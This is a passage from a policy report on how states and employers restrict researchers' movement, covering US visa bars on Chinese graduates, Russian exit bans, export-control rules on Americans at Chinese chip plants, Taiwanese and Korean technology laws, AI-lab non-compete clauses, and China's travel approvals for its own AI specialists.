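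Rubio's announcement was separate from a larger wave of cancellations in the spring of 2025, though press accounts sometimes merge the two. The larger wave affected students of many nationalities and had little to do with denying technology. The government ended the legal status of thousands of people already in the United States, often after a database search had turned up a minor encounter with the police. Students across the country sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, four of them filed *Chen v. Noem* on 11 April. Later that month the government began restoring students' records.

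### Policy in 2026 for AI and semiconductor researchers

Neither the 2020 proclamation nor Rubio's announcement names AI or semiconductors, though both are obvious candidates for a "critical" field. A Chinese student of machine learning can therefore still get a visa unless something in her record connects her with a suspect institution, in which case even years of work in America may not help her. The PIE News described a fifth-year doctoral student in AI for transport who had lived in the United States since 2018, visited her family in China, and could not get a visa to return. Officers cited the proclamation.

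American border officers refuse entry to some Chinese travellers who hold valid visas. Sing Tao's *20名中国学者遭美机场盘查拒绝入境 上月密大博士后研究员审问后堕亡* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy counted nearly 300 citizens whom American officers questioned and sent back between July 2021 and April 2024, more than 70 of them students with valid papers. China Daily counted over 30 students in computing-related subjects, including AI and cybersecurity. In April 2026 China's foreign ministry said that officers at Seattle had turned back about 20 scholars on their way to academic conferences, and CNA's *China tells travellers to use caution after 'malicious' US border checks* reported that the border agency had not immediately responded. These are Chinese government figures about American actions, and they are small compared with the tens of thousands of Chinese students who enter each year. Even a small chance of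 exclusion may be enough to deter a doctoral student from attending a conference abroad.

*‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) cites lawyers and activists who said the US government was targeting Chinese scientists more than before. The title refers to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted researchers, among others, over undisclosed ties to China.

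Another rule would affect every foreign doctoral student. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a regulation limiting student and exchange stays to four years, though visitors could apply for extensions, according to The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists*. American doctorates usually take five or six years. The University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* indicates that the rule has since been on hold.

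### Effects on enrolment and research

Chinese nationals received 40,034 student visas between May and August 2025, 34 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to figures from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, cited in LaChance (2026), *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*. Visas for Indians fell by 62 per cent over the same period, according to Sing Tao's *美拒發簽證10年新高華留學生大減34% 官媒抨國安為名搞限制* (2026). No equivalent of Proclamation 10043 applies to India, so most of the drop in both countries probably has general causes, such as the government's suspension of new student visa interviews for about three weeks from late May.

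It is also hard to isolate the Proclamation's effect on scientific output, because several other events came shortly before it. The China Initiative began in November 2018, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, started investigating grant-holders' foreign ties the same year. The pandemic closed consulates in early 2020, and the Proclamation followed in June. The best-known studies mostly measure the effects of the earlier events.

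*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and publication records to compare changes among ethnically Chinese students and scientists with changes in other groups. Between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. More went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. The student data end before the Proclamation and the pandemic, so neither can explain the fall in enrolment. The fall reflects worsening relations in general, including a 2018 decision to shorten the visas of some Chinese graduate students to one year.

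*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the NIH investigations using publication data from 2010 to 2021 on more than 113,000 scientists. It compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's, most clearly when the study accounted for how influential the papers were. Because the pandemic disrupted both groups, the comparison removes much of its effect. The remaining difference mainly reflects the investigation of people already in American laboratories rather than the exclusion of others.

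Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, used scientists' addresses on more than 200 million papers to track their moves, and found a steady rise in moves from the United States back to China. They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent on the faculty of American universities. About 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country, and 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and many who think of leaving may not go. Respondents mostly feared prosecution, which also affects citizens, who need no visa.

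A researcher could isolate the Proclamation's effect by comparing graduates of the 11 suspected universities with graduates of similar Chinese universities that officials do not suspect, before and after June 2020. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and read the same news about prosecutions. The Chinese graduate reports that CSET used would supply part of the data, though Beijing's own travel limits on AI specialists would make results from the most recent years harder to interpret.

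The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours immigration, has used a model to estimate the value of patents lost when the government blocks doctoral students. The PIE News reported the estimate as $210 billion over ten years for every 1,000 students blocked in a year. That is $210 million per student, which is hard to believe, especially as a university can often give the place to someone else.

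### Whether the bars have prevented technology transfer

The government can point to cases of concealment. Alex Joske, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimated in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018) that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 of its scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and found that some had hidden their military ties. In January 2020 American prosecutors charged Ye Yanqing, a former researcher at Boston University, with concealing that she was an army lieutenant. She had returned to China and has not stood trial. According to VOA, the authorities arrested Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, on the same day, and a court later sentenced him for lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme.

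These cases support the Proclamation less than they seem to. Lieber is American, so no visa rule could have stopped him. The Proclamation would have covered Ye, but according to the charges she lied on her visa application, and a rule based on declared affiliations works best against applicants who truthfully list institutions such as the Harbin Institute of Technology.

Officials have also cited joint research. In his June 2025 proclamation against Harvard (Federal Register, 2025), Trump relied on a congressional inquiry which found that Harvard researchers had worked with partners in China on projects that "could advance China's military modernization". This finding concerns what the research might do, and researchers can still collaborate by e-mail if one of them is refused a visa.

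The public debate lacks evidence that the bars have kept a technology from China's military. Refusal figures show how often officers used the rule, and Zwetsloot and colleagues took no position on whether it works. The government may hold secret evidence, and a transfer that never happened is hard to document. But the CSET figures suggest a limit on what the order could achieve. Of the 11 universities' roughly 86,000 graduates in 2019, about 8,800 continued their studies abroad, some two-thirds of them outside the United States. A student refused by the United States can learn much of the same material in a good Chinese laboratory, or in another country unless it also refuses them. The order could still matter in a field where American laboratories have skills that nobody else has, which is an argument for a short list of such laboratories.

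Universities mostly do not dispute that some research needs protection. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* states that the university has lobbied through professional associations for a reversal and for more transparency. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, told The PIE News that it understands the order affects only a small number of graduate students, but it also wants officials to explain their decisions. A stronger objection is that the order bars too many people while missing others it should stop. Some universities outside the presumed list have departments that do military work, and their graduates may pass the screen. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggested looking at individual departments and laboratories, which would correct both errors.

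### What a refused applicant can challenge in court

An applicant abroad has little legal recourse. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that Congress's power over immigration is strongest over the admission and exclusion of foreigners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains. Congress has given visa decisions to the State Department, and courts will not normally re-examine a consular officer's refusal, under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability. The Proclamation also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

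A narrow exception for Americans whose own constitutional rights are at stake comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors sued because the government had refused entry to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist they had invited to speak. The court held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, judges will not question it or weigh it against the professors' right to hear him. A refusal sheet that cites the Proclamation and names a university would very probably meet that standard. In 2024 the court narrowed the exception further, holding that an American woman had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted.

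Applicants can still ask a court to order a decision when the consulate has delayed unreasonably, but that may only bring a refusal sooner. Otherwise they can apply again with evidence that the officer got the facts wrong, or hope that officials find their entry to be in the national interest. A British applicant for clearance does have an internal appeal, though a poor one.

Recent lawsuits have tried to avoid the doctrine by challenging policies instead of individual decisions. In September 2025, 150 foreign students argued that only individual visa decisions are beyond review (Bloomberg Law, *Foreign Students Challenge Mass Visa Revocations in New Suit*, 2025). Two rulings have since allowed similar cases to continue, without deciding them. In March 2026 Patti Saris, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that courts could review the mass revocations of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Student Visa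 Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*, 2026). In July a California court let Chinese nationals proceed with a challenge to an alleged State Department policy of mass revocation (Setty, *Judge Says Student Visa Revocation Challenge Can Proceed*, 2026).

Those suits may not help someone refused under Proclamation 10043, because they concern people who already held visas and challenge the State Department's own policy. A refused applicant would have to challenge an order the president issued under section 212(f). The Supreme Court read that section as giving the president very wide discretion in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. A suit filed in February 2026 over a visa freeze for 39 countries makes the narrower argument that the section lets the president restrict entry but does not let the State Department stop deciding applications,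 according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Visa Freeze for 39 Travel Ban Countries Challenged* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs win, a Harbin graduate would gain little, because the consulate did decide his application.

The Dutch claimants won because their government had to show that a milder method would not work. American judges do not require the US government to show this when it refuses a visa, so it has never had to explain in court why checking applicants individually was not enough.

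## Limits that follow researchers after they leave a job

Limits on departing researchers apply to people who already have the knowledge, whereas visa rules and teaching bans keep people from acquiring it. When an engineer resigns, her employer can take back her notebooks but not what she has learned. Some states therefore stop such people from travelling or from working for certain foreign firms, and some companies use contracts to bar former staff from working for rivals for a time.

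### Travel bans on people who once held secrets

Arkadiy Bartik worked at Raduga, a Russian state design bureau that developed rocket and space devices, from 1977 until he resigned in August 1996. A few months later his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for foreign travel. The passport office followed Raduga's recommendation and refused to issue him one until 2001. This was an exit control, a rule that bars a person from leaving the country or requires official permission to leave. Russian law allowed such controls for up to five years after a person last had access to top-secret information, and a government commission could extend them to ten.

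Officials had to prove very little, as the facts in the European Court of Human Rights case *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) show. The Moscow City Court upheld Bartik's travel ban, relying on a report from the Raduga bureau and testimony from its deputy director for security that the bureau's documents were still top secret. Other enterprises never answered enquiries about whether some of the remaining information was still sensitive. The last undertaking Bartik had signed, in 1994, did not mention travel, so the government relied on an earlier one from 1989.

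In Strasbourg, Bartik relied on article 2 of Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention, which guarantees the freedom to leave any country, including one's own. The judges accepted that the ban had a basis in law and that national security was a legitimate aim, but they rejected it because the government had not explained how it protected any secrets. When Soviet officials devised the rule, they also censored letters, prohibited emigration and kept citizens from meeting foreigners unsupervised, so a travel ban closed one of the few remaining ways for information to leave the country. By the 1990s Bartik could write to foreigners or meet them in Moscow, so he could have passed on secrets without travelling to visit his father.

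A restriction that does not work is unlawful even if it is mild, and Bartik's was harsh, since he had been unable to travel abroad for the 24 years since he started at Raduga. The Russian courts had considered only whether the information was still sensitive, not whether a milder measure would do. By the time the judges awarded him the €3,000 he had asked for in damages, he had moved to the United States.

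The judges' reasoning is strong for facts and documents but weaker for tacit knowledge. Bartik could have posted figures to a foreign government, but not the experience he gained from 19 years of building missiles. A state that wanted to keep such experience at home would worry about a job abroad, not a family visit. The judges did not have to consider a job because Russia accepted that the trip was private. They noted that Armenia and Ukraine restricted only the permanent emigration of people who had held secrets, but did not say whether this was lawful.

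Russia might also have argued that keeping a man in the country preserves the threat of punishment, because its police cannot reach him abroad, but it does not seem to have done so. The same reasoning would justify confining anyone who might one day commit a crime.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, had already condemned such bans in more general terms. Its *General Comment No. 27* (1999), which interprets the Covenant's article on freedom of movement, gives preventing someone from leaving "merely on the ground" that he or she holds state secrets as an example of a restriction that would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality. The comment covers emigration as well as visits. Under the comment, states should also use precise criteria, decide quickly and give reasons. General comments do not bind states as treaties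 do, but the Strasbourg judges cited this one in support of their view. Because of the word "merely", a state could still argue for stopping a particular engineer on further evidence, such as a job offer from a foreign missile maker.

Russia's next case concerned Sergey Soltysyak, an army officer at the Baikonur launch site who knew the results of secret rocket tests. He had signed a contract accepting the travel restriction and received a 20 per cent pay rise. The government argued that this made him different from a civilian like Bartik, and that foreign agents or terrorists might get hold of what he knew. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the danger of abduction as conjecture because nobody had assessed the risk to him in particular. It added that Russia was by then the only Council of Europe member with such a ban on private travel, and so needed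 a "particularly compelling justification" for it.

Ten more men won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Gennadiy Berkovich had worked for a bureau that developed air-defence weapons and had sent him on business to France, China and Greece. Most of the others had served in the army or the FSB, the security service, and one of them had lost his right to travel because of a secret file about a property theft. Igor Boldyrev had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times while he was a serving soldier. After he left the army he could not go, even for his mother's funeral when she died in 2009. The state had thus restricted these men's travel more as their secrets became outdated. The judges called the state's claim that it was protecting them abroad disingenuous.

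The judges also rejected the argument that the men had consented. The contracts were standard forms that an employee could not negotiate, and the extra pay was for handling secrets and stopped when he left. In any case, they held that consent could not justify a restriction that had no connection with its aim.

These rulings changed little in Russia. When it joined the Council of Europe in 1996, the government had promised to end the bans, and the applicants in *Berkovich* estimated that they affected hundreds of thousands of people. In 2012 Russia's own Constitutional Court told officials to consider the kind of information and the purpose of the trip, but the European Court of Human Rights found no sign that the lower courts had begun to do so. More complaints followed, including one from a former FSB officer in *Baranov v. Russia* (2020). According to the European Court, Russia ceased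 to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, so people banned since then cannot win a case there.

The government has since tightened enforcement. Since 11 December 2023, people under a travel ban have had five days to hand in their passports, as RFE/RL reported, and the state cancels any they keep. The Bell's *Russia to confiscate passports of military and security personnel* lists people with access to state secrets among those affected. However, a 2023 law introduced humanitarian exceptions, which might have let Boldyrev see his mother. People who may still travel must notify both the FSB and the foreign intelligence service at least 30 days in advance, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB one month* (2024).

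Protocol No. 4 protects only people in countries that have ratified it, and Britain and Turkey have not. Courthouse News' *European rights court faults Turkey for derailing scholars' study abroad* describes how two academics whose passports Turkey had cancelled won their case under the right to private life instead. A British researcher would have to rely on the same right or on the Covenant, which Britain has ratified but British judges do not apply directly.

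### Qian Xuesen and the five-year wait

A defender of the Russian rule could say it is meant to hold people until their secrets are out of date. The United States tried this in the 1950s with Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources), a Chinese aerodynamicist at the California Institute of Technology who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance because they suspected him of communist ties. When he decided to return to China, the government stopped him from leaving.

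According to the Linda Hall Library, Qian spent the next five years effectively under house arrest but continued to teach. Catholic University of America's *Early Cold War* says the house arrest began in 1951 and lasted only three years, but both accounts agree that he could not leave the country until September 1955. Caltech says he was under constant surveillance and was barred from classified research. The government therefore kept him from learning new secrets while the ones he knew grew old, which is the purpose of a cooling-off period.

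According to a history page from Seton Hall University, regulations, a 1952 immigration act and a 1953 proclamation by President Truman let officials stop foreigners from leaving if their knowledge might endanger national security. Officials detained some 120 Chinese intellectuals for years. The restrictions also affected people with no obvious secrets to reveal. The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) reported on a student named Huang, who petitioned President Eisenhower together with 25 other Chinese students. They wrote that none of them had ever had access to classified information, and that some had not seen their wives and children for several years.

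In 1955 the US government let Qian go in exchange for 11 American prisoners in China. *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, an essay that circulates online, quotes Eisenhower as saying that what Qian knew in 1950 was "by now outdated" and common knowledge in the Soviet bloc. The quotation needs checking against the official record, but the reasoning is plausible and may have been correct about the secrets.

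Qian was still valuable to China after the United States had kept him from leaving for five years. Within about a year of his return he was running China's new missile research academy, and he led the country's rocket work for many years. China needed him because he knew which problems to tackle first and how to train several hundred engineers who had never seen a rocket, not because he knew the design of a 1950 American rocket. That kind of knowledge does not go out of date in five years, and teaching at Caltech probably kept it fresh.

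American officials later wrongly described the loss of Qian as a theft of designs. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) discusses a 1998 briefing in which the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Qian had worked on the Titan missile and taken its technology to China. He could not have done so, because the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, a month after he left.

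Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary who knew Qian, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". This may overstate Qian's importance. Soviet engineers gave China missiles, drawings and training in the late 1950s, and the first missile China built, tested in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. The delay may also have done China little harm, since in 1950 it was going to war in Korea and had hardly any industry that could have used his skills. But the case is evidence against cooling-off periods either way. If Qian mattered, five years were too few, and the government could have kept his skills from China only by holding him for most of his career. The government had also given him a reason to leave, since he decided to go after losing his clearance.

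### American citizens at Chinese chip plants

A state can restrict whom people work for while leaving them free to travel. The US Commerce Department did this on 7 October 2022 as part of a large package of export controls on advanced chips. Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical data, but this restriction applied to "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and asylum holders, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States.

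A US person needs a licence to support the development or production of chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones. The rule initially counted a plant as advanced if it made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND (storage) with at least 128 layers. Support includes shipping, transferring or servicing equipment and materials, or helping others to do so, even if nothing involved comes from the United States. The rule does not ban employment itself, and the Commerce Department soon explained that it did not cover clerical work. But a process engineer or a chief executive can hardly do the job without helping to obtain or service machines. By default, the department refuses licences for Chinese-owned plants.

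The legal basis is stretched. Congress had authorised controls on Americans' support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and a few other military uses. The department reasoned that advanced chips go into supercomputers, which help design such weapons, and informed the public that work at these plants might therefore count as support. The restriction applies even if an engineer's chips would end up in phones.

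American toolmakers immediately pulled staff out of Chinese plants, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many had grown up in China, made careers in Silicon Valley and gone back. They had to give up either their job or their citizenship, and some seem to have given up their citizenship. AMEC, which makes etching machines, listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American in earlier reports but as a Chinese national in the one published in 2025.

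The restriction lasts as long as the person remains a US person. A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. No individual seems to have been publicly prosecuted under the rule, so compliance has come from companies' caution and people's fear. In October 2023 the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed countries, most of them allies, so the rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms. The department has since amended the thresholds but does not appear to have withdrawn the rule.

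The rule is oddly suited to denying China expertise, because it selects people by legal status rather than by what they know. A Chinese citizen who spent 20 years at an American toolmaker may join a Chinese plant the week after he moves home, provided he takes no controlled data with him and has given up his green card. An American who learned the trade entirely in Shanghai may not take the same job. Washington uses legal status because it has a clear legal claim on its own citizens wherever they live and little hold over anyone else. Americans can escape the rule by renouncing their citizenship, but that is too great a sacrifice for the option to be worth much.

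### Taiwanese and South Korean rules on core technologies

Taiwan and South Korea have more to lose from departing engineers than almost any other economy, and both have written laws based on lists of technologies rather than on nationality.

A law that Taiwan amended in May 2022 restricts travel to mainland China by people who work on "national core key technologies" with government commissions, subsidies or investment above a set level. They need approval from a committee of officials, both during the work and for three years after it ends. Those who go without approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The first list of these technologies, from December 2023, contained 22, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. Because of the funding condition, the rule covers a researcher on a state-funded project but not an engineer whose work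 is funded entirely by a company such as TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. China goes further, requiring some of its own AI specialists to get approval for any travel abroad.

The other amendment made it a crime, punishable by five to twelve years in prison, to steal trade secrets in these technologies for a foreign power. It also applies to employees of private companies. In August 2025 prosecutors brought what was reportedly the first case, over TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They alleged that a former TSMC engineer had obtained the secrets to help his new employer, the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron. They did not allege that the secrets had gone to China.

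Another dispute involved both private and public restrictions. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice-president at TSMC, retired in July 2025 and soon joined Intel. TSMC sued him that November, alleging that he had breached his non-compete clause and trade-secret law, and prosecutors searched his homes. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations. Taiwan's government had designed these laws mainly with China in mind, but the two best-known cases concern employers from Japan and the United States.

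South Korea relies more on contracts. A 2006 law on industrial technology requires companies that hold a "national core technology" to protect it, including through agreements with their specialists on confidentiality and changing jobs. A law in force since August 2022 adds a category of designated experts in strategic technologies such as semiconductors, displays and batteries. A company can agree with such an expert that he will not join a foreign competitor for a period set in the contract. If it fears a leak, it can also ask the government for records of his trips abroad, provided he consents.

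In South Korea, the penalties are for leaking technology rather than for taking a new job. A 2022 law sets a minimum sentence of five years in prison for unlawfully sending strategic technology abroad. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years over memory-chip process data that had gone to the Chinese firm CXMT.

Disputes over a simple change of employer usually go to a civil court. A designer at SK hynix, which makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, left in July 2022 with a two-year non-compete clause and joined its American rival Micron. At SK hynix's request, a Seoul court issued an injunction at the end of February 2024, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day of breach. The clause expired that July, so the injunction covered less than five of its 24 months. Korean judges may also refuse to enforce such a clause,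 depending on the employee's position, the length of the ban, and whether the employer paid for it.

### Non-compete clauses at AI laboratories

A non-compete clause is a promise, usually in an employment contract, not to work for a competitor for a period after leaving. Garden leave has a similar effect. An employee who has resigned stays on the payroll through a long notice period but does no work. AI companies use both, and press reports do not always distinguish between them.

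The best-known example is Google DeepMind in London. In April 2025 Business Insider, citing former employees, reported non-compete clauses of six months for some developers who worked on Google's Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying them during that time. Google said that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that unhappy staff were contacting him about ways to get out of the clauses, and he urged people not to sign them.

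Non-compete clauses are much rarer in California, where most of the rival laboratories are. The state has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its law has also barred enforcement of clauses signed elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in April 2024, but a Texas judge set it aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. British courts will enforce a clause only if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate, and in late 2025 it consulted again on options that included a ban.

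Californian employers can still ask a court to restrict a particular person's work. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Xuechen Li, a former engineer at xAI, from working on generative AI at OpenAI, after xAI accused him of copying its confidential files. The judge based the order on evidence of what Li had allegedly taken rather than on his change of jobs.

The best evidence on how non-competes affect inventors comes from Michigan, which had banned the clauses since 1905. In 1985 its legislators passed an antitrust act that repealed the ban along with other older statutes, apparently without noticing. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between companies before and after the change. They compared Michigan with other states that continued not to enforce non-competes.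 Because nobody had lobbied for the repeal, a prior trend in inventors' careers is unlikely to have caused it.

Inventors in Michigan became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to the comparison group. The drop was larger for inventors with skills specific to their company and for specialists in narrow fields, who resemble the people technology denial targets. The study misses some moves because patents show a move only if the inventor files at both companies. Michigan is also unusually dependent on the car industry, although the researchers controlled for that. The effect is real but modest, since most inventors who would have moved evidently still did.

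*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015), a later paper on the same repeal, found that inventors, especially those with influential patents, became more likely to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce the clauses. A government that borrows the method faces the same problem, because a restriction that holds only at home encourages the best people to go where it does not apply. For example, a DeepMind researcher who wants to join a rival has a reason to prefer San Francisco to London.

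### How the restrictions compare

The table leaves out criminal penalties for disclosing secrets, which apply in all these countries whether or not a person moves.

| Restriction | How long it lasts | Pay while it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian travel ban | Up to 5 years after last access to secrets; up to 10 if extended | None | Russian courts, which have mostly checked formalities |
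| US persons rule | As long as the person has US status | None | The Commerce Department, on a licence application and appeal; courts only in narrow cases |
| Taiwanese travel approval | 3 years after the work ends | None under the rule | Administrative appeal, then the courts |
| South Korean expert agreement | Set by contract; two years in the SK hynix case | Depends on the contract | Civil courts |
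| DeepMind non-compete | 6 to 12 months, as reported | Salary, as reported | Civil courts |

Private clauses are the shortest of these limits, probably in part because employers pay researchers while the clauses apply. A laboratory that keeps a senior researcher idle for a year pays a year's salary, which in AI can be very large, so it has a reason to consider whether her knowledge is worth the expense. A ministry that bans someone from travelling pays nothing, so it lacks that reason. It also risks blame if it lets the wrong person leave, but not if it stops many harmless people from leaving. Some governments require private employers to pay. Taiwan, for example, limits non-competes to two years and requires compensation of at least half the employee's salary, but its government has no similar obligation to researchers who need its permission to travel.

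The second difference is who has to go to court. If a researcher ignores a non-compete, the company must sue, show that it has something to protect and persuade a judge that the clause is reasonable. The worst outcome for the researcher is normally an injunction and damages. Under a state ban, the researcher has to bring the challenge, often without knowing what the officials know, and may go to prison for ignoring the ban. Americans are in a particularly weak position because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for judicial review.

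The two differ less in consent than they seem to. Berkovich signed a contract, as a DeepMind researcher does, but the European Court of Human Rights gave little weight to a signature on a standard form that an employee could not change. The DeepMind researcher is better off mainly because she has other job offers when she signs. Someone who joins a laboratory straight from a doctorate, in a city with only one or two comparable employers, may have little more say over the terms than a Russian engineer had.

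A right of appeal is also worth less when a restriction is short. A six-month clause may well expire before a trial, and SK hynix, as an employer, lost most of its two-year restriction to the same kind of delay. For a researcher under such a short clause, being paid matters more than being able to sue. Being able to sue matters more under a five-year travel ban, because no salary would have let Boldyrev go to his mother's funeral.

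## China's travel controls on its own AI specialists

China requires selected AI specialists, many of them at private companies, to get official permission before they travel abroad, and has reportedly begun to apply the requirement to their spouses and children. These specialists are still in their jobs, whereas Russia's similar travel bans mostly affected people who had already left secret work. The Chinese government has neither published nor confirmed the requirement, and outsiders know of it only from journalists who cite unnamed people. In the summer of 2026 the government also published two sets of regulations that affect the same specialists, but neither contains the approval requirement.

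### From advice to approval

Beijing has for years controlled the travel of prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, and state companies commonly keep their senior executives' passports. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song 2022) lists limits on access to passports as one of three ways the state keeps people from leaving. In 2025 officials began to give private AI companies similar attention.

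Chinese authorities began by advising AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the advice fell short of a ban. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* lists the fears behind it: researchers might leak technical information, American companies might acquire valuable intellectual property, and a foreign government might detain executives as bargaining chips. The last fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of the United States. She could not go home for almost three years.

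DeepSeek, the company behind some of China's best-known AI models, reportedly began collecting its staff's passports at about the same time, though the year is uncertain. A May 2026 article in The Next Web dates this to March "earlier this year", but also to shortly after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. The article places the Journal's report at around the same time, which makes March 2025 much more likely. It is also unclear who wanted the passports, as The Next Web describes such demands as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance.

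In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving China while reviewing the company's sale to Meta. Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April officials demanded that Meta undo the purchase, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). Moving the company to Singapore evidently did not protect founders who were in China when the review began.

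On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. The report, which The Straits Times published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, adds that some AI engineers already had to tell the authorities about their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for permission. The Next Web's account of the same report went further, stating that companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports.

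On 28 September, Bloomberg reported a second extension of the controls. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had already notified several people. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covers the families of everyone whose own travel is restricted.

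The Decoder, The Next Web and Nusca all relied on Bloomberg for their articles about the May report, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles makes it look. Bloomberg cited more than one person, and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions. The story is believable because officials already treated state employees this way, but no official document or named specialist appears to have confirmed it.

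### How officials choose people for the list

Bloomberg's sources said officials add people to the list based on their perceived importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Officials have notified founders, researchers and executives, and plan to add more names over time.

Chinese officials are therefore choosing which individuals to restrict, apparently based on how much the country would lose if they left. British vetting instead considers whether a particular piece of research could help a weapons programme. A Chinese engineer need not have done anything suspicious to be restricted, and she cannot clear herself by showing that her plans are harmless, because the restriction depends on her being good at her job.

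The reports leave out which agency keeps the list, how long an approval takes, and whether the restriction ends if a researcher moves to less sensitive work. Nobody has published a count of the people affected. The Next Web wrote of several thousand researchers but gave no source for the figure.

There are no figures on refusals either, so it is hard to tell how severe the control is. If officials approve nearly every trip within a few days, its main effects are to delay travel and discourage some people from requesting it. If they approve only official delegations, it is close to an exit ban. Britain and the United States publish at least the total number of people they refuse, so outsiders can roughly judge how strict their schemes are.

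It is also unclear what would happen to a specialist who went to the airport without permission. Song and Guan (2026) describe the comparable position of Chinese public officials in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. An official who leaves without her employer's approval, or keeps a passport she should have handed in, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers can stop her only if a competent authority has formally barred her from leaving and notified them. If the same is true for employees of private AI companies, an engineer who still has her passport could leave and face the consequences later. But the approval she needs reportedly comes from government agencies, which could ask for a formal exit ban.

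### Exit bans under the regulations of July 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new exit and entry regulations on 22 July 2026, according to *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026). It published them on 31 July, and they took effect on 15 September. Some of the 19 articles deal with matters such as safety warnings for tourists and the registration of visa agents. Article 4, which *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026) gives in Chinese and English, lists three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving.

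| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | 6 months to 3 years after the person's return |
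| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

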